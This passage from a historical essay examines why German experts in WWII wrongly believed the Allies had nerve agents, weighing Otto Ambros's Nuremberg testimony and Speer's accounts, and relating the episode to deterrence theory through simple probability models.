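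The prewar pioneers whom Boczkowski and colleagues discuss worked in Europe, many of them in Germany, France and Russia, so American journals may have published little on the subject before the war. If so, a wartime gap would have been hard to notice. Some research on how phosphorus compounds block enzymes did appear in print in 1944, after Ambros's meeting with Hitler. A German who had taken silence as a sign of a secret weapon should have found this publication reassuring, but he could just as easily have taken it as proof that the Americans understood nerve agents. In that case he would have counted both silence and publication as evidence for his belief, and neither would have tested it.

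### How much silence is worth

An expert who concludes that a rival has something secret because the rival publishes nothing about it is inferring from silence. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the rival would be to publish nothing if it had no such secret. A simple calculation shows how much this matters, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody knows what odds a German expert would have given.

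Suppose a German expert starts with even odds that the Americans have a nerve agent. If they have one, he thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that their journals will be silent about the subject. If they have nothing, he still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of silence, because wartime censors are holding back all sorts of research. In 200 imaginary cases, half with the weapon and half without, he would see silence in 95 of the first hundred and 80 of the second. The weapon exists in 95 of those 175 silent cases, or about 54 per cent, so the silence raises his estimate by only about four percentage points.

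Now suppose that the chance of silence without a weapon is only 20 per cent. He would then see 95 silent cases with the weapon and 20 without it, so his belief should rise to about 83 per cent. The journals look the same in both examples, and only his view of how much the Americans would censor even without a weapon has changed.

His starting point matters too, as these results of the same calculation show.

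| Belief before noticing the silence | Belief afterwards, if silence is 80% likely without a weapon | Belief afterwards, if silence is 20% likely without a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |

Wartime America was much closer to the middle column. Its censorship covered DDT, nuclear physics and many other subjects, so the experts should have expected silence on any one subject with possible military uses. Continued publication would have been far more informative. Under the same assumptions, an expert who initially put the chance that the Americans had nerve agents at 50 per cent should have lowered it to 20 per cent on finding that they were still publishing freely, because a country with the weapon would publish in only 5 cases out of 100, compared with 20 for a country without it.

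The Germans had several clues, but they were not independent, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggests. The old papers, the patents and the Kazan school all showed much the same thing, that the chemistry was available to others, and the treated charcoal did not point to nerve agents at all. Five independent clues, each as weak as the silence in the first example, would together have raised even odds to about 70 per cent.

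### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made the same kind of inference in 1942 and was right. Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, was then a lieutenant in the Red Army. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union resume its own research. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short note on his life.

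The gap that alerted the Soviet physicist was real. The editors of Physical Review, the leading American physics journal, were withholding research relevant to the bomb because they feared that German scientists would use it. They published the papers only in 1946 (APS News, 2024).

Flyorov had better evidence than the Germans are supposed to have had. Fission had been discovered only at the end of 1938, and physicists had been publishing on it eagerly, so they were unlikely to have all lost interest at once. He had worked on fission himself and knew what ought to have been in the journals. Silence was improbable without a secret project, though general wartime censorship must have weakened the inference somewhat even for him.

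Flyorov also drew a more modest conclusion than the German experts did. He inferred only that the West was working on a bomb, which in 1942 it did not yet have. Silence is much better evidence of secret work than of success, because a government will usually hide a promising project whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a rival has a weapon, is secretly researching one it does not yet have, or is doing nothing. If silence is 95 per cent likely in each of the first two cases and 20 per cent likely in the third, finding silence should raise his belief in some kind of secret work from 67 to 90 per cent, but his belief that the weapon exists only from 33 to 45 per cent. A German who reasoned about phosphorus compounds as Flyorov did about fission would have concluded, correctly, that the Allies were studying them in secret.

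Flyorov's success is weak evidence that the method works in general. Historians remember his letter because he was right, and many others may have wrongly inferred secret weapons from a shortage of journal articles and been forgotten. Soviet intelligence also had ways of checking his conclusion, while German intelligence apparently never found out that the Allies had no nerve agents.

### Expecting the enemy to be like oneself

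German experts were probably swayed less by any single clue than by the assumption that their enemies were, in Kleber and Birdsell's phrase, "like themselves". This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival knows, wants or does the same things as oneself. The Germans had found tabun and kept it out of the public literature, so they expected other competent chemists to have found it too and could easily imagine that they were also keeping it secret. According to OUPblog, the Nazi authorities were especially keen on a chemical that would improve on the gases of the First World War. Schrader's work had disappeared into army secrecy, just as American work now seemed to be disappearing.

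The German planners' belief that they were years behind in gas would have made this worse. If a country that was behind had discovered tabun in 1936, it was natural to suppose that the countries ahead of it had done so earlier. An expert reasoning this way might have put the chance that the Allies had nerve agents at 80 per cent or more before considering the American journals. The journals would then hardly have changed his view, though they would have given him a good example to use when explaining it.

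The Germans had nerve agents and overestimated their enemies by assuming that they knew as much. American experts also judged the enemy's knowledge by their own, as in their comment on the "nerve gas" rumours in Tactical and Technical Trends, but this led them to underestimate the Germans because they had no nerve agents themselves.

It is harder to say how confident the German experts were. By 1945 they had developed detector papers for tabun, sarin and soman, which would have been useful if the enemy had used such agents, but also for protecting German troops from their own side's. Yet they had apparently not even mentioned tabun to Moritz Ney, the chemist in Metz they had trained to identify poison gas. If they had been sure that the Allies had nerve agents, they would have had good reason to tell the people responsible for detecting them. Their silence may just reflect an obsession with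 secrecy, but it suggests that at least some of those in charge only suspected that the Allies had nerve agents and were not actively preparing to face them.

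## What Hitler was told in May 1943, and how good the evidence is

The main evidence that anyone told Hitler the Allies knew of nerve agents is the testimony of Otto Ambros, who said he told him. Ambros described the conversation more than four years later, as a defendant in the IG Farben trial at Nuremberg. His account takes up little more than a page of the trial record, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. Later writers have relied heavily on this account, but some of what they report is not in it.

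### The conference of 15 May 1943

In 1943 Ambros headed Special Committee "C", a new body of industrialists concerned with poison gas. He told the court, in an earlier part of the testimony that the Mazal Library also reproduces, that it was one of hundreds of such subcommittees. He presented himself as an "ethylene chemist" whose prewar connection with gas came through ethylene derivatives, which include mustard gas. But according to von Hippel (2022), in an article on Churchill and chemical warfare, the German High Command had ordered Ambros in 1939 to build the tabun factory.

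Shortly before 15 May the Armaments Ministry summoned Ambros to Berlin by telegram, and he flew on to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Albert Speer and Walther Schieber, a senior official in Speer's ministry, were there with representatives of the General Staff and the heads of several industrial committees. Gas was the last item on the agenda and took an hour. Speer and Schieber outlined the general situation. Ambros then went through a table of the General Staff's requirements, current production and stocks.

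Hitler was at first disappointed that, for most types of gas, Germany had not met even half of the General Staff's requirements. After discussing the reasons, he asked, "What is the other side doing?", and he returned to the question repeatedly as they went through the main gases. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this for countries with petroleum, but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun: "In this we have a monopoly in Germany."

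Hitler was right, at least about the weapon, but his expert, Ambros, contradicted him. "I have justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad," Ambros recalled saying. He cited a 1902 publication on tabun and patents that covered sarin and the other new substances. He also said he was convinced that if Germany used the new gases, other countries would very soon be able to copy them and produce them in much larger quantities.

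The court took a recess at that point, and when Ambros resumed he described neither Hitler's reply nor any decision about using gas. His counsel had asked whether Hitler seemed to want to use it, and Ambros answered, "No, Hitler himself did not, but around him there were people who did." By his own account, then, Ambros attended a production review at which Hitler asked about the enemy. He did not claim to have talked Hitler out of an attack Hitler was about to order.

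### Two claims about tabun

The first of Ambros's two claims, that people abroad probably knew of tabun, was the famous mistake. It was narrower than in many retellings, because he did not say that the Allies had produced tabun or had any ready to use. HistoryNet sums up his point as "the Allies had it, too", which goes well beyond the words it quotes.

Ambros also claimed that after a German attack, other countries would copy the gas and then outproduce Germany. This makes more sense as a fallback argument than as a continuation of his first claim, because a country that already had tabun would not need to copy it. If the Allies would have needed a year or more to make useful amounts, Ambros overestimated their speed. But he had good reason to think that the United States could eventually make more of almost any chemical than Germany could.

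It is therefore hard to say how much of the advice was mistaken. If Hitler paid attention mainly to the second claim, he heard a fairly sound warning with an unrealistic timetable, but if he paid attention mainly to the first, he gave up a correct belief for a false one. Ambros's testimony does not show which claim Hitler gave more weight, or whether either made much impression on him.

Ambros based both claims on what chemists had published and what industry could do. He did not mention American journals falling silent, so his testimony does not support von Hippel's guess that he had misread that silence. He could have had the journals in mind too, but a defendant explaining why he had believed something false would have had little reason to leave out one of his better arguments. The journal story probably became attached to Ambros later.

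### What a foreign chemist could have read

According to HistoryNet, Frank Dinan, a chemistry professor at Canisius College in New York State, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912, a period that includes Ambros's date of 1902, and found no reference to tabun. But a search for tabun would miss Michaelis's 1903 article on a closely related compound. Ambros may have half remembered that article, which Boczkowski and colleagues discuss.

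A British or American chemist who read that article would have found no warning that the compound was poisonous. To develop a weapon from this obscure substance, he would have needed some other reason to make related compounds and test them on animals. Schrader's reason was that he was looking for insecticides.

Ambros could have made a much better case with Lange and von Krueger's 1932 paper, which did describe poisonous effects. Oddly, he went back to 1902 instead. Perhaps the people who briefed him knew the older paper, or he thought a discovery about forty years old would sound more like common knowledge. He may also have misremembered in court what he had told Hitler.

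The patents were a worse argument, because the tabun patent was secret. To a layman, "patented" suggests that the details are public, as they are for an ordinary patent, but Dinan argues that Ambros, as a member of IG Farben's board, must have known that this one was secret. The sarin patent was very probably secret too, since IG Farben had passed the formula to the army.

### The tabun expansion and the approach of August 1944

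The conference also discussed an Army High Command plan to expand tabun production. According to a passage on the French history site PHDN, Ambros testified that the plan was to go ahead but was withdrawn a few months later. He did not explain who withdrew it or why. Shortages are a likely reason, since tabun and explosives required some of the same scarce raw materials.

The meeting left a plan for more tabun in place. A government that expected its enemies to have tabun might want a larger stock in order to retaliate, so the plan is hard to reconcile only with the most dramatic versions of the story, in which a single remark from Ambros ended German interest in the weapon.

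Ambros said that the people who wanted gas warfare tried again in August 1944 through Speer, who called him in. He said that the situation was "exactly the same" as before, that his own attitude had not changed, and that Speer agreed with him, "and so it was again possible to prevent the use of this terrible weapon". Hitler was apparently not present, since Ambros also testified that he never spoke to Hitler again after May 1943. Nothing in his account shows that what he told Speer reached Hitler.

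The situation had changed in most respects. By August 1944 Allied armies were fighting in France, and the Dyhernfurth plant had been making tabun for more than two years. Ambros may have meant only that the technical arguments had not changed. German intelligence had had fifteen months to look for signs of Allied nerve agents, but he did not mention receiving any new evidence either way.

Two months later, in October 1944, Speer wrote to Hitler himself asking permission to stop producing gas, according to his Nuremberg testimony of 21 June 1946 (Famous Trials, *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*). He argued that, because of air raids, the chemicals used to make it were urgently needed elsewhere. By his account, Hitler replied that production must continue whatever happened. Speer's stated reason had nothing to do with Allied nerve agents. If Ambros's advice had deeply impressed Hitler the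 year before, Speer might have been expected to remind him of it, though an argument about supplies was also safer for an armaments minister.

### Ambros as a witness

Ambros had reason to present himself as a man who had held Hitler back. He was on trial with other managers of IG Farben, the company responsible for most of Germany's gas. One opinion in the case, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, cites a wartime estimate that IG Farben's share of gas plant capacity had reached 90 per cent by December 1942. The story earned Ambros a rare favourable remark from the judge, who wrote on the same page that he "may be credited" with helping to dissuade Hitler from using gas. The tribunal still convicted him for his use of slave labour.

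Ambros's own counsel asked the questions about the conference and made little effort to hide the answers he wanted. He remarked that "we can draw our own conclusions" about Ambros's attitude, and later asked Ambros to confirm that his point of view had been objective, which Ambros did.

But Ambros also turned down chances to improve his story. When counsel asked whether he had told the advocates of gas warfare, Ley, Goebbels and Bormann, that he opposed them, or had thought it wiser not to, he answered that he had not known or spoken to any of them. He had already conceded that Hitler did not want to use gas, which made Ambros's own intervention less important. A man inventing the episode would probably have given himself a larger part. Speer and Schieber were also still alive and could have contradicted him.

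The conference therefore probably took place much as Ambros described, and he probably did tell Hitler that tabun was no secret. His exact words are less certain, because he was recalling a conversation from years earlier and the published record is in English. Most later arguments depend on the phrases "known abroad" and "very shortly", which memory or translation could have changed.

Ambros had made a statement about gas before he testified in 1947 or 1948. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Otto Ambros*, an entry in the Harvard Law School Library's database, lists his affidavit of 21 April 1947 from the trial of Nazi doctors, which concerned chemical warfare agents and Karl Brandt, who had been Hitler's doctor. If the affidavit describes the conference, it would be slightly better evidence than the testimony, because Ambros gave it before his own trial began. He would still have had reason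 to protect himself, since prosecutors indicted him less than two weeks later.

Minutes from May 1943 would be much better evidence than either. Speer's conferences with Hitler left records, and at Nuremberg Speer referred to a surviving one from the autumn of 1942. For the gas discussion, neither HistoryNet nor von Hippel cites minutes or the study of the civilian side of German gas warfare that Schieber wrote for the American army in 1949. The absence of minutes proves little, because German offices destroyed their papers on chemical weapons so thoroughly, but it means that the account of the conversation depends on Ambros's memory.

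### Speer and Ochsner

Speer was the obvious person to confirm what Ambros said, but in his testimony on gas under cross-examination in 1946 he mentioned neither Ambros nor the conference of May 1943. He also did not suggest that Germany held back for fear of Allied nerve agents. He said the soldiers opposed gas because Allied air superiority would bring catastrophe on unprotected German cities. He came closest to the question when he said that both sides had researched every weapon they could think of because neither knew who would start chemical warfare, a remark that also appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*.

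This omission counts somewhat against the importance of Ambros's advice, but not against the conference having happened. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, was asking about the end of the war, when Goebbels and Ley were looking for desperate measures, so Speer had no particular need to mention a production meeting in 1943. Still, he was eager to show that he had worked against gas warfare, and it would have helped him to say that his own expert had warned Hitler about tabun.

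Some of Speer's testimony was exaggerated. He told the court that no respirator protected against the new gases, while the German experts whom Mills's team questioned thought that the ordinary mask would protect a man who was not taken by surprise. He said that about three factories had worked "at full speed" until November 1944, although Germany never completed its large sarin plant. Both statements made the danger sound greater and his effort to stop it more impressive. He had better support for his claim to have cut off supplies. His letter to Hitler still existed in 1946, and he said the Allies had established that production slowed around the turn of the year. But German industry had other problems that winter, so he may not have caused all of the slowdown.

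Speer also told the court that he had planned to kill Hitler with gas in early 1945. The Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript records that a witness named Stahl had written of Speer asking for poison gas to do this. The project also records Speer saying that he gave up the plan after finding that a new four-metre-high chimney surrounded the Chancellery's air intake. Some of this may well be true, but Speer was on trial for his life and was describing a brave act that circumstances had prevented, which is a reason for caution about his other accounts of secret resistance.

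Speer and Ambros are also not fully independent witnesses. Speer's testimony was in newspapers around the world within days. Grey River Argus' *War Crime Trials* (1946), a report in a New Zealand paper, covered the new gases, the pressure from Goebbels and Ley, and Speer's claim to have held back production. Anyone following the trials could have known this version by the time Ambros testified. Ambros named the same three advocates of gas warfare as Speer had, while admitting that he had met none of them. He may have heard their names from Speer in August 1944, as he implied, or picked them up from the earlier trial.

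HistoryNet's account of Ambros's warning about mustard gas may not be independent confirmation. It attributes the warning to Speer's memoirs, but the conversation it quotes matches the English text of Ambros's testimony almost word for word. The American government published that testimony in 1953, long before Speer's memoirs came out, so even a close account by Speer could have drawn on it.

General Hermann Ochsner wrote from a soldier's point of view. In the passages that SIPRI quotes, he described a "decision of our Supreme Command" not to use gas and defended it by citing the enemy's material superiority and growing air power. He mentioned neither Ambros nor Allied nerve agents there. He even thought that, on battlefield grounds alone, gas offered good prospects of success against the Normandy landings. He had a motive for stressing the high command's "sober deliberations", because they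 put professional soldiers in a good light. But he had no obvious reason to hide a belief in Allied nerve agents, since it would have made their caution look even more sensible.

### Did Ambros mislead Hitler on purpose?

In 2011 Dinan proposed a more flattering explanation, that Ambros knew his claims were false and made them to keep Hitler from using tabun. He cited the missing publication of 1902 and the secret patent as evidence. He also believed that Speer, who opposed gas warfare, had brought Ambros to the meeting so that they could talk Hitler out of it. The Daily Mail's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* went further, suggesting that Ambros might be one of the century's greatest unsung heroes.

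The patent is Dinan's best evidence. Ambros was senior enough to know that it was secret, and it is hard to see how he could honestly have thought it revealed tabun to foreigners. The missing publication is much weaker evidence, because Michaelis's article shows that Ambros need not have invented the reference. He could have known that German chemists had described something close to tabun around 1902 and assumed that foreigners could read the description.

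His presence at the conference can also be explained without a conspiracy. He headed the committee on gas, and somebody had to present the production figures. The Armaments Ministry's telegram is what one would expect whether Speer wanted a useful ally or just someone to present those figures.

The biggest problem for Dinan's argument is that Ambros never claimed to have lied. At Nuremberg, it would have helped him greatly to say that he had deceived Hitler to prevent gas warfare. His counsel all but invited him to say so, but Ambros insisted that he had spoken objectively as a technical expert. He may have feared that admitting to one lie would make the judges doubt the rest of his testimony, or he may not have wanted former colleagues to think he had betrayed his country. But either motive would need to be strong enough to explain why he gave up what looks like his best defence.

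A deliberate lie would also have been risky, because Schieber was a chemist and the officers present might have known whether the army's patents were secret. Ambros did not report any objections. Other German experts apparently held the same mistaken belief, so his claim may have sounded reasonable to the people in the room.

Ambros most likely believed that foreign chemists could know about tabun and stated the case more firmly than his evidence allowed. He may have done so partly because he did not want Germany to start a gas war. The surviving evidence cannot rule out that he deliberately misled Hitler.

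Later accounts make the meeting more dramatic, which makes the deception look more certain. In HistoryNet's version, the meeting was about whether to use gas on the advancing Allies after Stalingrad, and Hitler "abruptly left" when he heard Ambros's answer. Von Hippel, relying on a popular history of chemical weapons, describes a debate about using gas against advancing Soviet forces and writes that Ambros convinced Hitler. But the Eastern Front was fairly quiet in mid-May 1943, and the Germans were preparing their own offensive at Kursk. Ambros did not mention Hitler leaving abruptly or showing any sign of being convinced. The Daily Mail calls Ambros "a scientist close to Hitler", though he testified that he never spoke to Hitler again.

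## How a capability that does not exist can deter

Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, and those beliefs can be wrong. In *Deterrence and Perception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that one actor deters another by convincing him that the expected punishment for an action outweighs its expected value. The expected punishment depends on the opponent's own estimates of how severe it would be and how likely it is. An opponent who wrongly believes that a weapon exists can therefore be deterred as much as if it did, at least until the fighting tests that belief.

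### When the belief is decisive

Consider a planner who has a nerve agent and must decide whether to use it first. He expects to gain B from doing so. He is certain to lose C when the enemy retaliates with the older gas that he knows it has. If the enemy turns out to have nerve agents as well, he will lose a further N, and he puts the probability of that at p. The units can stand for whatever he cares about, such as divisions, cities or months of war. First use pays only if

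B > C + pN

This condition does not depend on the enemy's actual arsenal. If B is smaller than C, the older gas is enough to deter him, even if he knows for certain that the enemy has no nerve agents. If B is larger than C + N, he goes ahead even if he is certain that the enemy has them. His belief is decisive only when B lies between C and C + N, where he holds back if p is above (B − C)/N.

Suppose B is 10, C is 8 and N is 20. The threshold is then 2/20, so any p above 0.1 deters him. If he puts the chance of enemy nerve agents at 15 per cent, he expects to lose 8 + 3 = 11 to gain 10. But if C is 12, he loses more than he gains even when p is zero, so the belief makes no difference. The table keeps C at 8 and N at 20 and varies only B.

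| Gain from first use (B) | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| 6 | Holds back whatever he believes |
| 10 | Holds back if p is above 0.1 |
| 18 | Holds back if p is above 0.5 |
| 26 | Holds back if p is above 0.9 |
| 30 | Goes ahead whatever he believes |

With a threshold as low as 0.1, the planner can correctly think that the enemy probably has no nerve agents and still hold back. Jervis (1988) points out in *War and Misperception* that a single outcome cannot refute a judgement of probability. So a German who put the chance of Allied nerve agents at 15 per cent would not have made an obvious error, even though the Allies had none.

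The same planner would go ahead only if he were more than 90 per cent sure that the enemy had no nerve agents. People are often overconfident. In experiments that Jervis cites, people gave ranges that they were 90 per cent certain contained the right answer, but most people's ranges contained it only about 75 per cent of the time. A planner who knew he was prone to overconfidence would have another reason to hesitate.

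N depends on what he thinks the enemy has. Nerve agents already loaded into bombs could do their extra harm at once. If the enemy would need a year to produce any, the war might be over first. If that reduced N from 20 to 4, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and a vague suspicion would no longer be enough.

Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, treats it as an open question whether leaders' perceptions matter at all. He discusses Arnold Wolfers's comparison of states in extreme danger to people in a burning house. Nearly everyone would run for the exits, so nobody needs to study how each person decided. Likewise, any planner whose B is below C would hold back. If B is between C and C + N, two planners with the same gains and losses could choose differently because they believed different things about the enemy. Jervis doubts that real decisions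 are often as clear as the decision to flee a fire, because leaders who had no real choice would not hesitate or argue as much as they do.

### Risk, time and disagreement

The inequality assumes that retaliation is certain. If the planner thinks there is only an even chance of it, he halves the whole right-hand side, and in the first example the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The economist Thomas Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* that a country's threat to defend its own territory is readily believed, but a threat to fight on behalf of others has to be made persuasive. Churchill's promise to retaliate on behalf of the Soviet Union was harder to make persuasive because keeping it would have exposed British cities to German gas.

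The inequality also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 as equal to a certain loss of 2, though many people would not. As Jervis puts it, "losses hurt more than gains gratify". This can make a false belief in enemy nerve agents less important. If the planner in the first example counts every loss double, the loss from the older gas alone counts as 16 against a gain of 10, so he holds back whether or not he believes the enemy has nerve agents.

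A desperate leader may be less cautious. Jervis argues that states trying to deter an opponent often fail to see how bad the opponent thinks it would be not to act. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they found the American demands intolerable. In the inequality, B has to include the losses a leader hopes to avoid by acting, so B can grow as he loses the war. C can also shrink if he cares little about what the enemy threatens to destroy. Jervis's example is Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, whom nobody could have coerced by threatening his cities.

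A planner who thinks the enemy will soon have nerve agents might conclude that he should use his own now, while he still has the advantage. Jervis considers a country especially likely to strike when it thinks it can win at once, sees little chance of a settlement and expects its military position to get worse. A warning that other countries would soon copy a weapon could therefore either encourage or discourage its use, depending on whether the listener expected to win before they caught up.

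The inequality describes a single person who estimates and compares all four numbers, and this simplification is the hardest to repair. In a real government, a chemist might estimate p, the army B and the air force C, while the leader who decides may never compare them. These people may also want different things. The result then depends on whose estimate reaches the leader and whom he trusts, which a formula with a single p does not capture.

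The estimates are also not independent of one another. Jervis finds that people tend to think the policy they favour is better on every count, even when the counts are unrelated. Supporters of a nuclear test ban, for instance, believed that tests were a serious danger to health and had little military value, and that a treaty would lead to further agreements. Opponents disagreed on all three points. An official who already opposed gas warfare might similarly come to think that it would gain little, that retaliation would be terrible and that the enemy probably had nerve agents. His high p would then be partly a result of his opposition, so correcting it might not change his mind.

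### Real weapons, bluffs and doubts

Schelling uses a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* to show the difference between having a weapon and being safe because of it. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police unharmed, because he carries nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the device that would set it off. The chemist explains that the explosive alone does not protect him. He is protected, as Schelling quotes him, by "the belief those people have in my will" to set it off. This is deterrence by a real capability, but the police would have been just as careful if the flask had held water and they had believed it was nitroglycerin.

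If the flask had held water, the chemist would have been bluffing. A bluffer knows he lacks the capability he claims and has to keep the other side from finding out. Schelling gives a possible example from 1959, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West wanted war over Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling suspects that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could hit Washington at the time.

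A government practises deliberate ambiguity when it keeps its rivals unsure whether it has a capability. It can do this whether or not it has the capability, and without making a false claim. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite the Iraqi ruler Saddam Hussein, who had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. He appears to have chosen ambiguity in both periods. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States and its allies still invaded in 2003, giving the suspected weapons as their main reason.

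Israel has also left it unclear whether it has nuclear weapons, probably for a different reason. An open announcement could bring sanctions or start a regional arms race, while a strong suspicion may deter almost as well. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, describes a country with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack first if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity then makes sense depends on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq, facing Iran and the United States, looks like such a case.

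Unintended deterrence occurs when a state holds back because it fears a capability that its enemy neither has nor claims to have. Jervis writes that states can be deterred by "figments of their own imagination", which he calls self-deterrence. His main example is the British fear in the 1930s that Germany would destroy London from the air at the start of a war. The British overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25, based on little more than the few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study. The German air force existed mainly to support ground troops and had neither the plans nor the aircraft for such a campaign.

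Jervis thinks that these mistakes were motivated. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the idea that bombers could decide wars, so it had reason to believe in a German bomber threat. Those who wanted to appease Hitler could use the estimates to argue that war would be too destructive, and their opponents could use them to argue for rearmament. In Jervis's view, the pessimistic estimates were as much a product of British policies as a cause of them. This makes the British case a somewhat awkward example of deterrence by a false belief, because some of the people who held the belief might have favoured the same policy without it.

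The supposed Allied nerve agents are in one respect a purer case of unintended deterrence. Germany had encouraged the British fear by exaggerating its air strength, whereas the Allies did nothing to make Germany think they had nerve agents. They could not have bluffed or been deliberately ambiguous about a weapon they had never identified. They did keep their research on organophosphorus compounds secret, but to hide what they had learned, which was much less than the Germans feared. The closest they came to deliberate deception was the small American nitrogen mustard plant, and that concerned a blistering agent both sides already knew.

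Allied deterrence combined a real threat with an unintended one. Churchill and Roosevelt openly threatened to retaliate with gas, and the Allies had mustard gas and phosgene to do it with. Only the extra fear of nerve agents, the pN in the inequality, was unintended. The two threats may have worked together, because neither leader said which gases he would use. A German who already believed the Allies had nerve agents could easily have assumed that Churchill's promise to use gas "on the largest possible scale" included them.

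Nobody knows how common unintended deterrence is. Jervis remarks that pessimistic judgements may keep states at peace, and that nobody could then find out whether the judgements were right. Historians have very little to explain when a government holds back because of an imaginary danger. The German belief came to light because Germany lost the war and the victors could question its chemists and put some of them on trial.

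### The secret weapon that deterred nobody

Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, but its enemies did not know about it. An Allied planner who applied the same inequality to starting gas warfare in 1943 would have put the probability of German nerve agents close to zero. However large N really was, pN would also have been close to zero, so the tabun would have added almost nothing to his expected losses. The Allies did worry about German gas on the Normandy beaches, but they had the older kinds in mind. By contrast, with N at 20, a German planner who thought Allied nerve agents 30 per cent likely would have added 6 to his expected losses, even though the Allies had none.

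Schelling writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "threats are no good if they cannot be communicated". His example is a child crying too loudly to hear a parent threaten to give it something to cry about. Words alone are often not enough, because the other side needs evidence it can judge for itself. A man can send a signed cheque by post, but he cannot prove over the telephone that the signature is genuine, and he cannot prove that his gun is loaded just by saying so.

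The American experts who doubted the "nerve gas" rumours of 1942 had no such evidence. To deter the Allies with tabun, Germany would have had to overcome that doubt, perhaps by demonstrating the weapon or letting them obtain a sample. Either would have helped Allied chemists copy it and prepare defences. Keeping tabun secret made sense if Germany might later want to use it by surprise, but it meant giving up any deterrent effect the weapon could have had.

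Schelling also mentions a suggestion by the physicist Leo Szilard that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution. Szilard's reason was that if the country was not preparing a surprise attack and wanted its enemy to know, a spy might be the only witness the enemy would trust. A country could also use spies to reveal that a hidden weapon was real. German secrecy about tabun was so strict that this could hardly have happened even by accident.

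Schelling's rule is advice for someone who wants to deter an opponent on purpose, and who normally has to send a message to create the necessary belief. Schelling says that the success of a threat depends on "the credulity of the other party". The Allies never communicated a threat to use nerve agents, but no message was necessary because German experts had already concluded, from their own chemistry and their assumptions about foreign chemists, that the Allies had them.

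### When doubt replaces a weapon

Baliga and Sjöström built a mathematical model to examine whether the world could be safer if weak states were allowed to hide whether they have advanced weapons. In the model, a big power known to have such weapons faces a small power that starts without any. The small power can pay to develop some, though the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who cost little and never make a mistake. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

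The small power is usually "normal", but there is a small chance that it is "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists. The big power does not know which it faces, and inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell what sort of government owns them. The big power may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist, and the small power does not know which. A dove never attacks. A hawk attacks even a normal opponent that is armed. An opportunist attacks an unarmed opponent, but not an armed one that it thinks is normal.

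An example with invented numbers, which leaves out the crazy type, shows how doubt can protect the weak. Suppose the big power loses 10 more by attacking an armed opponent than by attacking an unarmed one, and loses 2 by leaving an armed opponent in peace. If it knows the truth, it attacks an unarmed opponent for any gain above 0 and an armed one only for a gain above 8. If it puts the chance of weapons at one half, it attacks for any gain above 4. An opportunist that stands to gain 3 then leaves even an unarmed opponent alone, though it would attack if it knew there were no weapons. But one that stands to gain 6 attacks even an armed opponent, which it would not do if it knew about the weapons.

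Doubt also affects whether the small power arms itself. In the model, every opportunist attacks a state that full disclosure shows to be unarmed, so under disclosure the small power always tries to get weapons. If nobody can see what it has, its weapons no longer change the chance of an attack and are useful only once an attack comes, so a normal small power may decide not to pay for them. Ambiguity can thus substitute for weapons, which goes against the usual argument that inspections make the world safer.

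How well ambiguity works depends on the cost of arming. If weapons are very expensive, the small power will not try to get them even with inspections, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know whether it has. Between these extremes, every type of big power is better off with ambiguity. The small power may not be, because although ambiguity protects it when it is unarmed, a big power may attack it when it is armed, wrongly believing that it is not.

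Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message before the small one decides whether to arm. In one outcome, some opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and accept that the small power will then arm. Doves and hawks send a conciliatory message, because they have already decided whether to attack and want the small power to stay unarmed. This outcome does not hold if there are too many hawks compared with doves, because the small power then has good reason to distrust a conciliatory message.

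Joel Sobel's earlier model, from 1992, treated each country's strength as fixed. Weak countries gained from ambiguity about strength, while strong countries disliked the ambiguity because it stopped them from taking advantage of weak ones. Baliga and Sjöström reached a different result by letting the weak country choose whether to arm.

The model's result depends on armed states having a reason to keep quiet about their weapons. If showing weapons always made an attack less likely, every armed state would show them, and observers could conclude that a silent state was unarmed. In the model, a small power hides its weapons because revealing them risks making it look crazy. In the war, states kept weapons secret for different reasons, mainly to preserve surprise and prevent copying, but the effect on an observer was similar. The Germans were keeping their own nerve agent secret, so they had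 no reason to take Allied silence as a sign that the Allies had none.

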